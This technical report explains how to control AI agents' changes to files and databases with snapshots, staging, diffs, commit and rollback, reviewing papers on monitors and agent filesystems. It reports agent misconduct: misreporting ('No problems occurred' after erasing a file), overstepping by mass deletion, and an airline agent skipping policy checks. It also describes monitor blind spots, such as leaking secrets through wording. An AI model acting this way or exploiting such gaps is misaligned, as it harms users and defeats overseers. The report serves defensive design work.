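# Enforcing before-and-after specifications on AI agents by snapshot, diff and rollback

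## What it means to check an agent by comparing before and after

Before-and-after checking is a way of controlling what an AI agent does to files, databases and other stored data. A program outside the agent records the data before the agent starts, keeps the agent's changes apart from the real data while it works, and then checks the two versions against a written rule. The program applies the changes to the real data if they pass and discards them if they fail. Most of these techniques are decades old. Database engineers developed them so that a failure would not leave an update half finished, and security researchers later used them to try out software they did not trust. They matter for AI agents because it is hard to tell from an agent's commands what the agent will change.

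### From tool call to effect

An agent is a language model that an ordinary program, the harness, runs in a loop. The harness sends the model a request and descriptions of tools, such as a file editor, a database client or a shell (a text interface for giving a computer commands). The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness runs the call and returns the result, and the model writes the next call. A session can run to hundreds of rounds, as Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which draws on 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. The state consists of the files, database rows, process memory and settings that these calls can change.

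Checking an agent's tool calls, where its text turns into action, can miss harmful effects because a command's text may not show what it will do. For example, `cargo build`, which compiles a project in the Rust language, also runs any build scripts in the project and its dependencies. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which a malicious dependency's script reads the user's SSH key (a login credential) and rewrites the shell's configuration, while the approval prompt shows only `cargo build`. Similarly, `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script will do. Different commands can also have the same effect, so a filter that blocks the deletion command `rm` doesn't stop an agent from deleting files with Python's `os.remove`.

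The agent's own account is no substitute for comparing the state before and after it acts. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file.

### The tea-price task

The rest of this report uses one example task. A shop keeps its products in a database and its documents in a directory. An agent must raise the price of the 40 products in the category "tea" by 5%, add a line to the file CHANGELOG.md, and send one notice to a team channel.

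Suppose the database lists a tin of Darjeeling at 4.41 after the agent has run. That price is right if the tin cost 4.20 before, but if it cost 4.00, the agent has applied the 5% rise twice, from 4.00 to 4.20 and then to 4.41. The final table is the same in both cases, so a test that reads only that table can't tell them apart.

The rule therefore needs two arguments, the initial state s and the final state s′. Such a rule is called a before-and-after specification, written φ(s, s′), and it is true exactly when s′ is acceptable given s. For the tea prices, it requires each new price to be 1.05 times the old one, up to rounding. The part of the specification that covers what must stay unchanged is called the frame condition. Here it covers the coffee prices, the tea descriptions, the earlier lines of the changelog and every other file. People rarely state the frame condition when they assign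 a task, so an agent that gets all 40 prices right can satisfy the literal request even if it also empties the coffee category.

Running the update twice is an ordinary accident. A tool call times out after the database has applied the change, the model receives an error message, and it issues the same update again. If the monitor records a new s before every attempt and checks each attempt separately, each one shows a rise of exactly 5% and passes, but the shop ends up with a rise of 10.25%. To catch the repeated update, the monitor has to use the s it recorded at the start of the task. This still doesn't catch the error if somebody launches the whole task a second time by mistake. A condition on s alone can catch that, such as requiring that the changelog does not yet mention the rise.

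### The cycle in six steps

1. Snapshot. The monitor, the program outside the agent that observes its changes and decides whether they take effect, records the initial state. A snapshot is a recorded version of files or of a database to which one can return. A checkpoint also includes the memory of running processes.
2. Run on staged state. Staging keeps the agent's changes apart from the real state while presenting them to the agent as if they were already real. Outgoing messages and calls go into an outbox, a queue that releases nothing before the decision.
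3. Diff. The monitor computes the list of differences between the two states. After a good run of the tea task it holds 40 changed prices and one added line, and a single notice waits in the outbox.
4. Check. The monitor evaluates φ(s, s′), and it may also put the diff in front of a person.
5. Commit or abort. To commit is to make the staged changes real and release the outbox; to abort is to discard both.
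6. Roll back if needed. When a mistake surfaces only after the commit, rollback returns the state to the earlier snapshot or checkpoint.

Step 2 must meet a requirement from *One-way Isolation*, a 2005 paper by Sun, Liang and colleagues on running untrusted programs. After a write, a later read must return what it would have returned if the write had really happened. An agent that updates the tea prices and then queries them to check its work must see the new prices. If it saw the old ones, it would probably run the update again.

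The tea task also involves three separate systems: a database, a file directory and a chat service. If a commit succeeds in one and fails in another, it can leave the shop with new prices and no record of them. Two-phase commit is the standard protocol for preventing this. A coordinator tells the systems to commit only after every one of them has confirmed that it can.

Rollback can undo changes only inside the snapshot boundary, which encloses the state that the mechanism can record and restore. Once colleagues have read the notice in the team channel, restoring the database does not change that. The remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, such as a correction in the same channel or, if money has moved, a refund.

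Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, a system that runs agents inside transactions, put the commit step into a formula:

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here T is the task, E its outgoing effects, and W and D its local writes and deletions. The task may commit only if it satisfies the constraints Cₜ, nothing in E has already left, and the system can still restore everything in W and D. The constraints are the user's current intent, the authority the user has granted, and the system's policy. They are indexed by t because any of them can change while the agent works, so a permission that held at the start may have lapsed before the commit.

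### Approving beforehand and auditing afterwards

Chen and colleagues also argue that any safeguard is limited by the part of an agent's execution history it can access, which they call a projection. If a harmful history and a harmless one have the same projection, the safeguard cannot reliably distinguish them. For a command-approval prompt, the projection is the text of the command and whatever came before it, so a clean `cargo build` and a poisoned one look the same. For a test of the final state, the projection is s′, which is why such a test fails on the tin at 4.41. A before-and-after check uses s, s′ and the outbox, so it can distinguish more cases, but not two runs that do different things along the way and have the same s, s′ and outbox.

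Judging the whole task at once also reveals harm that no single step contains. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent investigating an outage reads application logs containing an API key, summarises the failures, writes a note and prepares a message to the on-call channel. Each call is reasonable, but together they could carry the key from the log through the summary into the message. Cordon records such derivations as well as the changed state. On 45 multi-step workflows with this general kind of risk, plain execution let the violation through every time, imitations of existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. The 14 is a result for the imitations, not for any actual product, but it fits the argument about projections.

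Sensitive reads still need approval in advance. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent cannot unread a secret, so a decision about reading the SSH key has to come before the read. Their filesystem, YoloFS, therefore asks the user about sensitive reads as they arise and leaves file changes for review at the end.

Auditing has the opposite weakness. It provides complete evidence, but only after the damage is done. *Application-Level Isolation and Recovery with Solitude* (Jain, Shafique and colleagues, 2008) describes the group's experience with Taser, an earlier system that logged all activity on a machine so that an investigator could trace an attack and reverse its changes. The logs took up a lot of storage and analysis was slow. Worse, the tracing marked legitimate activity as suspect. If an attacker altered the password file, for example, every later login was marked as suspect because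 it read that file. An administrator could be confident of removing everything the attacker had changed or of keeping everything legitimate users had done, but not both. Staging avoids much of the work of separating the two sets of changes because it never mixes them.

### Where the parts come from

The idea of a rule about states goes back to work on proving programs correct. Hoare's 1969 paper *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* introduced the notation P {Q} R, which means that if the precondition P holds before program Q starts, then R holds when Q has finished. The paper's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction and leaves a quotient q and a remainder r. Its R requires that r be smaller than y and that x = r + y × q. Hoare called this condition necessary but not sufficient for correctness. For example, a program that sets x, q and r to zero satisfies it for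 any positive y, because R constrains only the final values and doesn't tie the final x to the x that the program received.

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) describes the keyword `old` in the programming language Eiffel, which lets a postcondition refer to values from before a routine ran. A routine that adds a child to a tree node has the postcondition `child_count = old child_count + 1`, where `old child_count` is the value on entry. This small before-and-after specification shows how easy it is to leave out the frame condition, since a routine that added one child and scrambled the others would pass. Meyer also used contracts to assign fault to the caller when a precondition is broken and to the routine when a postcondition is broken. By the same rule, if the tea category breaks the task's precondition by holding 38 products when the agent starts, the error lies with whoever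 wrote the task.

Commit and abort come from databases. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defined a transaction as a transformation of state that is atomic (all or nothing), durable (its effects survive failures) and consistent (the transformation is a correct one). *Principles of Transaction-Oriented Database Recovery* (Haerder and Reuter, 1983) introduced the acronym ACID, in which the I stands for isolation, meaning that concurrent transactions do not interfere with one another. For the tea task, atomicity means that either all 40 prices change or none do. φ specifies what consistency requires, because a database has no built-in way to determine that 5% was the right rise.

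Research on untrusted software then extended commit and abort to whole programs. In *Alcatraz*, Liang, Sun and colleagues consider a downloaded program that builds photo albums. It has to read the user's pictures and write albums beside them, but it could also add an attacker's key to the file that controls remote logins. Forbidding all writes would stop the attack, but it would also stop the program from creating albums. A virtual machine would contain the program, but it is hard to reproduce the user's real environment inside one. *Alcatraz* instead uses one-way isolation, in which the program reads the real system but writes to a private copy. The user then inspects the changes and commits or discards them.

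The real files may change in the meantime, and the designs handle this differently. Sun and colleagues chose not to delay other programs on the machine, so a conflict can appear at commit, and the user then reruns the task or merges the files by hand. *Operating System Transactions* (Porter, Hofmann and colleagues, 2009) describes TxOS, a modified Linux designed to prevent conflicts. A programmer encloses a series of operations in a transaction, and the system suspends competing updates or aborts the transaction. TxOS can then undo a failed software installation without losing unrelated work, whereas restoring a snapshot of the whole disk erases anything other users have saved since it was taken.

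TxOS also has a limit that applies to agents. If a program sends a message inside a transaction and waits for the reply, it waits forever, because the system holds the message until the transaction commits, and the transaction can't commit until the reply arrives. An outbox can therefore hold the tea notice, which needs no answer, but not a call whose result the agent needs for its next step.

Jain and colleagues' Solitude isolates programs much as Alcatraz does. It also keeps tracing files after a user commits them to the real system, so that a mistaken commit can still be repaired. Because it traces only those files and whatever they influence, it needs far less logging than Taser did.

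### What a learned agent changes

Hoare's paper opens with the claim that all the consequences of executing a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. An agent's program text is a short loop around a model, and what the agent does depends on the model's numerical weights. Nobody can deduce the agent's next thousand tool calls from those weights or search them for intent. An analyst who takes apart the photo-album program may find the instruction that plants the key, but a model has no corresponding line. A before-and-after check judges one run instead of proving something about all possible runs, so it needs only two states and a rule and does not need access to the model.

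Listing the permitted actions in advance does not work well either, because the files an agent needs depend on the task and become clear as it works. Zhong and colleagues found that loose fixed policies left project files open to damage, while strict ones blocked legitimate builds and tests until users switched them off. One user of the coding tool Cursor disabled its delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

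Older isolation systems relied on a person to judge the results. On its project page for Alcatraz, Stony Brook University described this as an advantage, because users could run a program and examine the results without specifying correct behaviour beforehand. That suits someone trying out a single photo program. But an agent that changes prices every day produces a new diff every day, and a reviewer who sees the 40 new prices without the old ones will miss a rise that was applied twice, just as a test of the final table would, so someone has to write down what the 5% refers to.

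## Writing a specification that can be enforced at commit

The 5% in the tea task refers to the prices in s, and one line of the specification can say so. The other lines take more thought, because φ has to cover everything the agent could have changed, not only the 40 prices. φ is easiest to write in four parts: the change the task requires, the frame condition, invariants that the final state must satisfy whatever the starting state was, and limits on the size of the change. φ is true when all four hold.

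### The tea-price rule in full

Let pᵢ be the price of product i in s and p′ᵢ its price in s′, and treat the outbox as part of s′.

1. Required change. For every product i whose category in s is "tea", p′ᵢ = round(1.05 × pᵢ, 2). The new CHANGELOG.md consists of the old one plus one line at the end. The outbox holds a message to the team channel.
2. Frame condition. The same products exist in s and s′, and every field has the same value in both, except the price of a tea. Every other table is the same, and so is every file except CHANGELOG.md.
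3. Invariants. In s′, every price is above zero and every product belongs to a category that exists.
4. Size limits. At most 40 rows and one file differ between s and s′, and the outbox holds at most one message.

If φ omits the required change, an agent that does nothing passes, because the coffee prices are intact, all prices are positive, and zero changed rows is within the limit. Without the frame condition, φ accepts a run that sets all 40 prices correctly but also rewrites the tea descriptions. The size limit doesn't rule this out, because the descriptions are in the same 40 rows as the prices.

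The required change and the frame condition fix nearly everything in s′, so the invariants matter when s was already wrong. If a tin was mistakenly entered at 0.00, a 5% increase leaves it at 0.00. This satisfies the required change, but the invariant blocks the commit. The invariant would also block the commit if a coffee unrelated to the task were priced at 0.00, so a shop with untidy data may prefer a weaker version that forbids only violations not already in s.

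Size limits also catch errors in s. Suppose an import the night before filed 300 coffees under tea. The rule takes the category from s, so it requires a rise for all 340 products, and the frame condition allows it. Only the 40-row limit stops the commit, because a person who knows the shop set it. Limits are also useful where nobody can write a precise frame condition. An agent that tidies a code project may have good reason to touch any file, but a 5% limit on deleted files would have stopped the Cursor agent that deleted 90% of a project.

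A rule can also be too strict in ways that only show up in use. Suppose the price of a tea rises from 4.10 to 4.305, exactly halfway between two cents. If the database rounds halves up and the monitor rounds them to the nearest even digit, the database writes 4.31, the monitor computes 4.30, and a correct run fails. Many databases also record the time of the last update in each row, so a frame condition that requires everything else to stay exactly the same rejects every successful run. The rule's author has to exempt that column, which can then hold any value. A weaker condition, such as requiring the new time to fall between the start and end of the session, closes most of that gap.

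### Rules that people write

A person can write the tea rule because the task is narrow and they know the shop. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how well developers do this kind of work. It examined the checks around 496 calls to language models in 40 popular open-source agent systems. For each call, one AI agent read a description of the call's purpose, without the code, and listed the constraints the program should enforce. Another agent listed the constraints the code did enforce, and human reviewers checked both lists. The developers had put checks before and after 82% of the calls, but the code failed to meet 63% of the expected constraints, and only 5.3% of the calls met all of theirs.

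These constraints apply to a model's replies, not the state of a database, so the percentages don't carry over directly to φ, though the kind of mistake probably does. Codewhale, one of the 40 systems, runs a model's reply as Python whenever the reply contains a specially marked block, without checking whether anybody approved running it. A tea rule that only confirmed that 40 prices had changed would have the same fault.

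Weng and colleagues kept the code away from the agent that derived the expected constraints because an analyst who reads the code first tends to repeat its omissions. The same reasoning applies to φ, since a person who writes the frame condition after looking at the agent's diff will tend to allow whatever is in it. It is therefore better to write the condition before the run.

They also rank constraints by what it takes to break them. A constraint that appears only in the prompt fails whenever the model makes a mistake or follows an instruction that an attacker has planted in its input. One that code checks fails only if the check has a bug. One that the program enforces by withholding a capability doesn't fail at all. "Leave the coffee prices alone" could be a sentence in the request, a line of φ, or a database account with no permission to update coffee rows. φ belongs to the middle rank,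 so any part of the frame condition that a permission can express is worth enforcing that way too.

### Rules that come with the tool

Several systems attach rules to tools so that nobody has to write a new rule for every task. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each tool t a Hoare-style contract, {P} t {Q}, where P must hold before the tool may run and Q must hold before the system accepts the result.

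This resembles a before-and-after rule, but neither condition reads the real state. ToolGate keeps a symbolic state, a table of named facts it currently treats as true, such as the working directory. It checks P against this table, and Q against both the table and the tool's reply. For a tool that lists files, Q requires the reply to match the listing already in the table for that directory, so ToolGate rejects a correct reply if the disk has changed since. The problem is worse for tools that write. If Q for a price-update tool requires the reply to report 40 updated rows, a reply with that number passes whether or not 40 rows changed.

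The tool has also already run by the time ToolGate evaluates Q. If Q fails, ToolGate discards the reply, marks the tool as failed and tries the next suitable one. In a worked example, a weather service leaves the humidity out of its answer, and a second service supplies it. Retrying is harmless for a weather report, but in the tea task the first tool could raise the prices and return an incomplete reply, and the second tool would then raise them again.

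On MCP-Universe, a benchmark that connects agents to real services, the contracts rejected 29.4% of all tool calls, 17.6% because of P and 11.8% because of Q. More than half of the rejections by Q were for empty replies. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate was 57.0% with both conditions, 52.5% without P and 46.2% without Q. Both conditions therefore help agents finish their tasks, and checking results helps more than checking beforehand. The experiments did not measure whether the tools left everything else unchanged. Another reason to wait for a replication is that the paper's conclusion describes an evaluation of when models should refuse to use a tool, which does not match its experiments.

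*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) combines tool contracts with rules about the order of calls. A typical rule for an airline agent is that before it cancels a reservation, an earlier call must have confirmed that the passenger has not flown any part of that reservation. A language model drafts the rules from the airline's written policy, and people compare them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each of three benchmarks and produced 98 rules. Soteria's monitor blocks any call that would break a rule. Like ToolGate, it checks a tool's postcondition only against the inputs and the reply, but it aborts the run if the check fails, because a failure means the contract does not describe the tool correctly.

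Across 207 tasks and four models, Soteria's agents broke no rule. Without a guardrail, the same models kept every rule in 42% to 90% of tasks, depending on the model and the benchmark. The evaluation used the same rules that the monitor enforced, so the perfect score shows that the monitor works but not whether the rules capture the policy. He and colleagues report that they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, even though people had already validated the first version.

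Soteria's effect on useful work was mixed. On the retail benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4% of tasks without a violation with Soteria, against 46.5% with the best alternative. Soteria also gives the agent a plan that it has tried to verify before the first call, so the rules alone don't explain the gain. On a benchmark of file and document tasks, the same model completed 18.6% of tasks with Soteria and 30.2% without any guardrail, although without one it broke rules in more than half of the tasks it completed.

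In one of the airline runs, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The unguarded agent upgraded one to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled both without checking for flown segments. The benchmark gave full credit because the final database matched the expected one. A φ that required only the two cancellations would also have passed the run. To catch the missing check, the monitor can treat its own log of the agent's tool calls as part of s′. φ can then include a rule about order, such as "every cancellation follows a check of the same reservation", because the rule is now a condition on the final state.

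### Rules that a model infers

The contracts in *ToolGate* and *SOTERIA* start from documentation. In *Contract2Tool*, Babu and Iyer (2026) also gave models records of earlier calls, with the state before and after each one. The models had to infer which facts a tool needs, which facts it produces and how risky it is. With both documentation and records, the best model reproduced the reference contract exactly in 77% of cases.

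The records supplied details that the documentation left out. Several models concluded from the documentation that a calendar search produces a list of events, but the next tool in the workflow needed the identifier of one event. A filter used the contracts to decide which tools to show the agent at each step. It showed the right tool at 84.1% of 283 steps with contracts the best model inferred from documentation, and at every step with contracts inferred from the records. Agents completed 98% of tasks with inferred contracts and 99% with the reference ones, compared with 77.5% when they saw all 100 tools at once.

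All the tools were synthetic, and their replies were simulated. More importantly for φ, the contracts only controlled which tools the agent could see. Nothing checked a final state against them. The contracts also could not have served as a frame condition, because they list what a tool produces, not what it must leave unchanged. Babu and Iyer recommend human review for tools that send, delete or share things.

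Inferring φ from past runs has a further weakness. Weng and colleagues point out that a specification extracted from a program describes what the program does, which may differ from what it should do. If enough of the recorded 5% price rises ran twice after a timeout, a model could infer that a rise of 10.25% is normal. It is safer for the model to draft the rule from the request or the policy and for a person to correct the draft before the agent starts.

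### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a run

A correct φ is useful only if a monitor can enforce it. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes which policies a mechanism can enforce by watching a program run. The monitors in that analysis can only halt the program before it takes a forbidden action, so they can enforce only safety properties. If a run violates a safety property, it does so at a specific point, and nothing that happens later in the run can repair the violation.

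"Never delete a product" is a safety property, because once the agent deletes a product, nothing it does later can undo the violation. The tea rule is not a safety property if the agent works directly on the real database. After 20 updates the required change is incomplete, but 20 more would complete it. A monitor that halts the agent there leaves the shop with half its teas at the new price. If the monitor lets the agent continue and the agent crashes, the shop is in the same position. The frame condition isn't a safety property either, because an agent might overwrite a coffee price by mistake and then restore it. φ accepts the final state, but a monitor that halts at the first write to a coffee row would end the run before the agent could restore the price.

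The monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) has the same limit. It blocks a tool call only if the call would break a rule permanently. If a rule requires a later response to an event, the monitor keeps the rule open during the session and records a failure only if the session ends without the response. By then it is too late to block earlier calls, which may already have changed the real state.

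### Why holding changes back is enough

Monitors can do more if they may alter a run instead of only ending it. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, added the powers to suppress actions and insert new ones. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, analysed the resulting monitors, which they call edit automata. An edit automaton reads the program's actions one at a time. It can suppress an action, store it, and insert it later, once the run so far shows that the action is acceptable. Staging and committing apply this technique to a whole session.

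The theory sets two requirements for such a monitor. Soundness means that everything the monitor lets through satisfies the rule. Transparency means that the monitor does not change the effect of a run that already satisfies the rule. Soundness alone is of little use, since a monitor that discards everything the agent does will never let a bad change through.

A monitor that holds back every change until the end meets both requirements for any decidable rule φ. A rule is decidable if some program can determine, in finite time, whether any given pair of states satisfies it. Suppose the agent takes the actions a₁, …, aₙ and then stops.

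1. The monitor makes a copy of the state, s₀ = s. For each action aᵢ, it suppresses the action on the real system and applies it to the copy, so that sᵢ = aᵢ(sᵢ₋₁). It gives the agent the reply that the copy produces.
2. Since the monitor has suppressed every action, the real state is still s when the agent stops. The copy is now s′ = sₙ.
3. The monitor evaluates φ(s, s′). It gets an answer in finite time, because the session has ended and φ is decidable.
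4. If the answer is true, the monitor inserts a₁, …, aₙ into the real system in order. The real system starts from s and so ends in s′.
5. If the answer is false, the monitor inserts nothing, and the real state remains s.

The real system therefore ends either in a state that φ accepts or in the state where it began, which gives soundness. When φ accepts, the real system ends where the agent would have taken it without a monitor, which gives transparency. The argument requires only that φ be decidable. Once the agent works on a copy, only the commit reaches the real system. In Schneider's terms, "no commit unless φ(s, s′) is true" is a safety property, and even a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce it.

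The monitor guarantees only that either φ(s, s′) holds or nothing has changed, which is slightly weaker than φ. In the tea task, an unchanged state does not satisfy φ, because the prices have not gone up. The monitor can prevent changes that violate φ, but it could guarantee the price rise only by raising the prices itself, which would make the agent unnecessary.

The proof also depends on the copy producing every reply the agent needs before it stops. A copied database can answer a query about tea prices, but it can't supply a bank's answer to a payment request. The monitor must either let such a request through before the agent stops or accept the deadlock that TxOS runs into. Replaying the actions also assumes that they have the same effect the second time and that nobody else has changed s in the meantime.

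Decidability is rarely an obstacle in practice. A loop over rows and files can check the tea rule. "The new build script never hangs" is undecidable in general, but a monitor can check that the tests pass within ten minutes, which is often good enough. A rule that uses a language model to judge whether the changelog entry is accurate also returns an answer, but the answer may vary between runs, and the monitor enforces the model's judgment rather than accuracy itself.

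If an agent runs as a permanent service, its session never ends, so the monitor has to divide the work and commit at points where φ holds. These points should fall between tasks, not between attempts at the same task, or a repeated price rise would again pass.

Some rules still can't be enforced because they depend on events that the monitor can't control. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and works out which policies are enforceable given that distinction. The monitor can only observe the passing of time, for example. In the tea task, it can enforce "The new prices never go live after nine" because it controls the commit, but it can't enforce "The new prices are live by nine" because the agent may still be working at nine.

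### Two states are not two runs

φ(s, s′) compares the states at the beginning and end of one run, not two separate runs, so a monitor can judge the run without knowing about any other. It is therefore a property by the test Basin gives in *Enforceable Security Policies*, a set of slides with the same title as Schneider's paper, which is that whether a run is acceptable depends on that run alone.

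"No secret influences the output" fails the test. It means that two runs which begin with the same public data must produce the same output, even if their secrets differ. For all runs t and u:

public(sₜ) = public(sᵤ) ⇒ output(t) = output(u)

Clarkson and Schneider named such rules hyperproperties. A hyperproperty applies to a set of runs, and examining a single run is not enough to determine whether it holds.

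Suppose the tea shop keeps its suppliers' prices secret, but the agent can read them. If the shop's profit on tea is low, the agent posts "Tea prices rise by 5% today", and if it is high, the agent posts "Tea prices go up by 5% today". Both notices do what the task requires, so φ accepts both. But a reader who knows the pattern can tell from the wording whether the profit is low or high. Only a comparison of runs with different supplier prices would expose the pattern. Holding the notice back until the end of the session doesn't help, because there is still only one run to check.

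The monitor could stage a second run by restoring s, changing the supplier prices and starting the agent again, but comparing the runs would prove little if the agent uses a language model. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so two notices can differ even if the prices had no effect, and two identical notices do not rule out a difference at some third set of prices.

A stricter rule about single runs is more practical. Soteria, for instance, records which earlier results contributed to a call's arguments. It uses this record to require that a refund amount comes from the reservation, but a monitor could also use such a record to block any notice that draws on supplier prices. This becomes very restrictive once the model has read those prices, because anything it writes afterwards might depend on them. A simpler solution for the tea task is to put the exact text of the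 notice into the required change. The wording then can't vary with the supplier prices, although φ will reject harmless notices that use other words. The fixed text protects only the notice, so an agent could still leak the prices in a way that leaves no diff.

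## Snapshotting and staging changes to files

A monitor that holds changes back needs a copy of the state for the agent to work on, and it can protect only what that copy covers. Agents do a good deal of damage outside the project directory where the user starts them, and copying only that directory, the obvious choice for files, would not prevent it.

### Which files to cover

The best evidence on this is a collection of 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues gathered, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and a US government database of security flaws. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action. The collection includes 158 reports of confirmed harm, 49 that demonstrate an attack, and 83 that point out a weakness but show no harm.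 The figures on harm come from the first two groups, 207 reports in total, minus those that lacked the relevant detail. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

In 42% of the cases, the harm reached outside the project. It affected system files in 15%, the user's other files in 14%, and secrets such as login keys in 13%. Agents often have good reason to work outside the project, since package managers write to shared directories and many programs keep their settings in the user's home directory. One agent that was installing a tool server corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, losing every server configuration and access token in it. Another removed the whole set of build tools while trying to fix a missing header file. A snapshot of the project directory would not have helped in either case. A wider snapshot wouldn't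 undo the leak of a secret, so the argument for one rests mainly on the 29% of cases that involve system files and the user's other files.

Among cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable. In 23% the user lost everything affected, and in 17% the user lost part of it, such as work not yet committed to version control. Another 29% took substantial effort to repair, for example from backups, and the remaining 31% were easy to repair.

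The study is better evidence of where agents can damage files than of how often they do, because these percentages describe public complaints and nobody counted the sessions that went well. Someone who reverses a bad edit in ten seconds has little reason to write about it, so the 40% is probably too high as an estimate for all accidents. Harm that nobody notices mostly goes unreported, which biases the sample the other way.

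### A hidden Git repository

Many coding agents take snapshots with Git, the version control system that most programmers already use. To keep these snapshots out of the project's own history, the harness creates a second repository in a hidden directory. It works roughly like this:

1. The harness looks through the project directory for files that have changed since the last snapshot.
2. Git computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of each changed file and stores the contents under it. Identical files take up space only once.
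3. Git stores a tree, which is a list that matches file names to hashes. The tree is the snapshot.
4. The agent edits the real files.
5. To roll back, the harness writes the contents listed in the tree back into the directory.

This is a snapshot without staging, because the agent edits the real files in step 4. If φ rejects the result, the harness can restore the old contents, but other programs may already have read the new ones.

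Git also leaves out files that a user might expect it to include. Most projects list files for Git to ignore, usually build output and often `.env`, where developers keep passwords and settings. Docker's *Snapshots*, the documentation for a Docker Agent feature, says that the hidden repository copies the project's ignore rules and skips new files larger than 2 MiB. If an agent empties an ignored `.env`, there is no old version to restore. By contrast, Cline's *Checkpoints* says that the coding agent Cline captures everything, including files that Git does not track.

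Snapshots usually leave out files outside the project too. Kiro's *Checkpointing* lists this among the limits of the Kiro command-line agent. The agent also deletes its hidden repository when the session ends, so a user who discovers a mistake after that can't use it to go back.

When a project contains another Git repository, Git can record a reference to one of the inner repository's commits instead of copying its files. *Checkpoints and /rollback*, Nous Research's documentation for its Hermes Agent, warns that uncommitted work in the inner repository is then unrecoverable. Hermes blocks a full rollback to such a snapshot, which is safer than restoring only part of the project and reporting success.

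Permissions are easier to overlook. Git records whether a file is executable, but not who may read or write it. If an agent makes a private key readable by every user on the machine, Git reports no change.

The snapshots are also at risk. Zhong and colleagues point out that a project's Git history sits in an ordinary directory, which the agent can delete or overwrite. Google's *Checkpointing* describes a feature of the Gemini CLI coding agent that keeps its repository in the user's home directory instead. This makes accidental damage less likely, but an agent with a shell and the user's permissions can still reach the repository unless a sandbox prevents it.

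### Copy-on-write overlays

An overlay does hold changes back. It combines a read-only base layer, which is the original directory, with a delta layer that receives the agent's changes. The agent sees the two as one directory. Linux includes an implementation called OverlayFS, and Turso's *Copy-on-Write Overlays* describes the same design in AgentFS, the company's filesystem for agents:

1. When the agent reads a file, the overlay looks in the delta layer first and then in the base.
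2. When the agent first writes to a base file, the overlay copies the whole file into the delta and changes the copy.
3. When the agent deletes a base file, the overlay puts a whiteout in the delta, a marker that hides the original.
4. To abort, the monitor deletes the delta. To commit, it applies the delta to the base.

Because of step 2, changing one byte of a large file means copying all of it. Turso estimates that a 10 GB project with 1 MB of changes needs about 1 MB in the delta, but that holds only if the changed files are small. To rename a base file, OverlayFS by default copies the whole file into the delta under the new name and leaves a whiteout at the old one. AgentFS also treats a rename as a deletion and a new file. A monitor that counts whiteouts would therefore count every rename as a deletion, and an agent that tidied up file names could exceed a 5% limit on deleted files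 without losing any data.

Overlays are also awkward for undoing a single command, because the delta holds only the combined result of everything the agent has done. To be able to restore an intermediate state, the monitor has to freeze the delta after each command and stack a new one on top. Lookups then have to search a growing stack, and OverlayFS failed at about 50 snapshots in Zhong and colleagues' tests.

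Checking φ(s, s′) with an overlay relies on the base staying unchanged, because the overlay does not record s. If a colleague adds a line to the real CHANGELOG.md while the agent is working on its copy, the agent's copy won't include that line, and a simple commit will replace the colleague's version with the agent's. A monitor can detect the change if it stores a hash of each base file when the overlay copies it, then compares that hash with the base file's current hash before committing.

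### Filesystems with built-in snapshots

ZFS and Btrfs can take snapshots without a separate tool because they normally avoid overwriting live data. When a program changes part of a file, the filesystem writes the new data to free space on the disk. It then writes new versions of the index blocks that lead to it, up to a new root.

1. To take a snapshot, the filesystem keeps the current root. This takes very little time or space.
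2. As the agent works, new data becomes reachable from new roots, while the old root still leads to the old data.
3. To roll back, the filesystem makes the old root current again.

Such a snapshot includes ignored files, large files and permissions. But rolling back a whole-disk snapshot also erases work that other people did after it was taken, a drawback that TxOS avoids. Zhong and colleagues note that a ZFS rollback also discards the evidence of what went wrong. A narrower snapshot covers only directories that somebody chose in advance. Snapshotting filesystems such as ZFS also use their own disk formats, so a machine that uses another format has to migrate its data first.

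An administrator can stage changes with ZFS or Btrfs by giving the agent a writable copy of a snapshot instead of the live files. Committing the agent's changes then means applying them to the live files, with the same risk of overwriting a colleague's work as in an overlay.

### How YoloFS stages a change

Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that sits on top of the existing one, which serves as its base. A command-line program runs each of the agent's commands with YoloFS as the root of the file tree, so it covers the home directory and system files as well as the project. It avoids copying files on a rename by storing their contents separately from their names. It uses three structures:

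- The flat file store is a directory of numbered files. It holds the contents of everything the agent creates or changes.
- The override tree, which the kernel keeps in memory, records where to find each changed path. A path can point to a numbered file in the store, to a file in the base, or to nothing. Paths that are not in the tree come from the base as usual.
- The session journal is a file on disk that receives a record each time the override tree changes.

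Suppose the shop's directory contains CHANGELOG.md, an old price list called old-prices.csv, and a 2 GB file called photos.zip. The agent adds its line to the changelog but also tidies up the directory.

| Agent's action | Override tree | Journal record |
|---|---|---|
| Opens CHANGELOG.md for writing | CHANGELOG.md points to stored file 1, a copy of the original | S (stage) CHANGELOG.md 1 |
| Adds the line | No change; the line goes into stored file 1 | None |
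| Deletes old-prices.csv | old-prices.csv points to nothing | D (delete) old-prices.csv |
| Renames photos.zip to tea.zip | tea.zip points to photos.zip in the base; photos.zip points to nothing | R (rename) photos.zip tea.zip |

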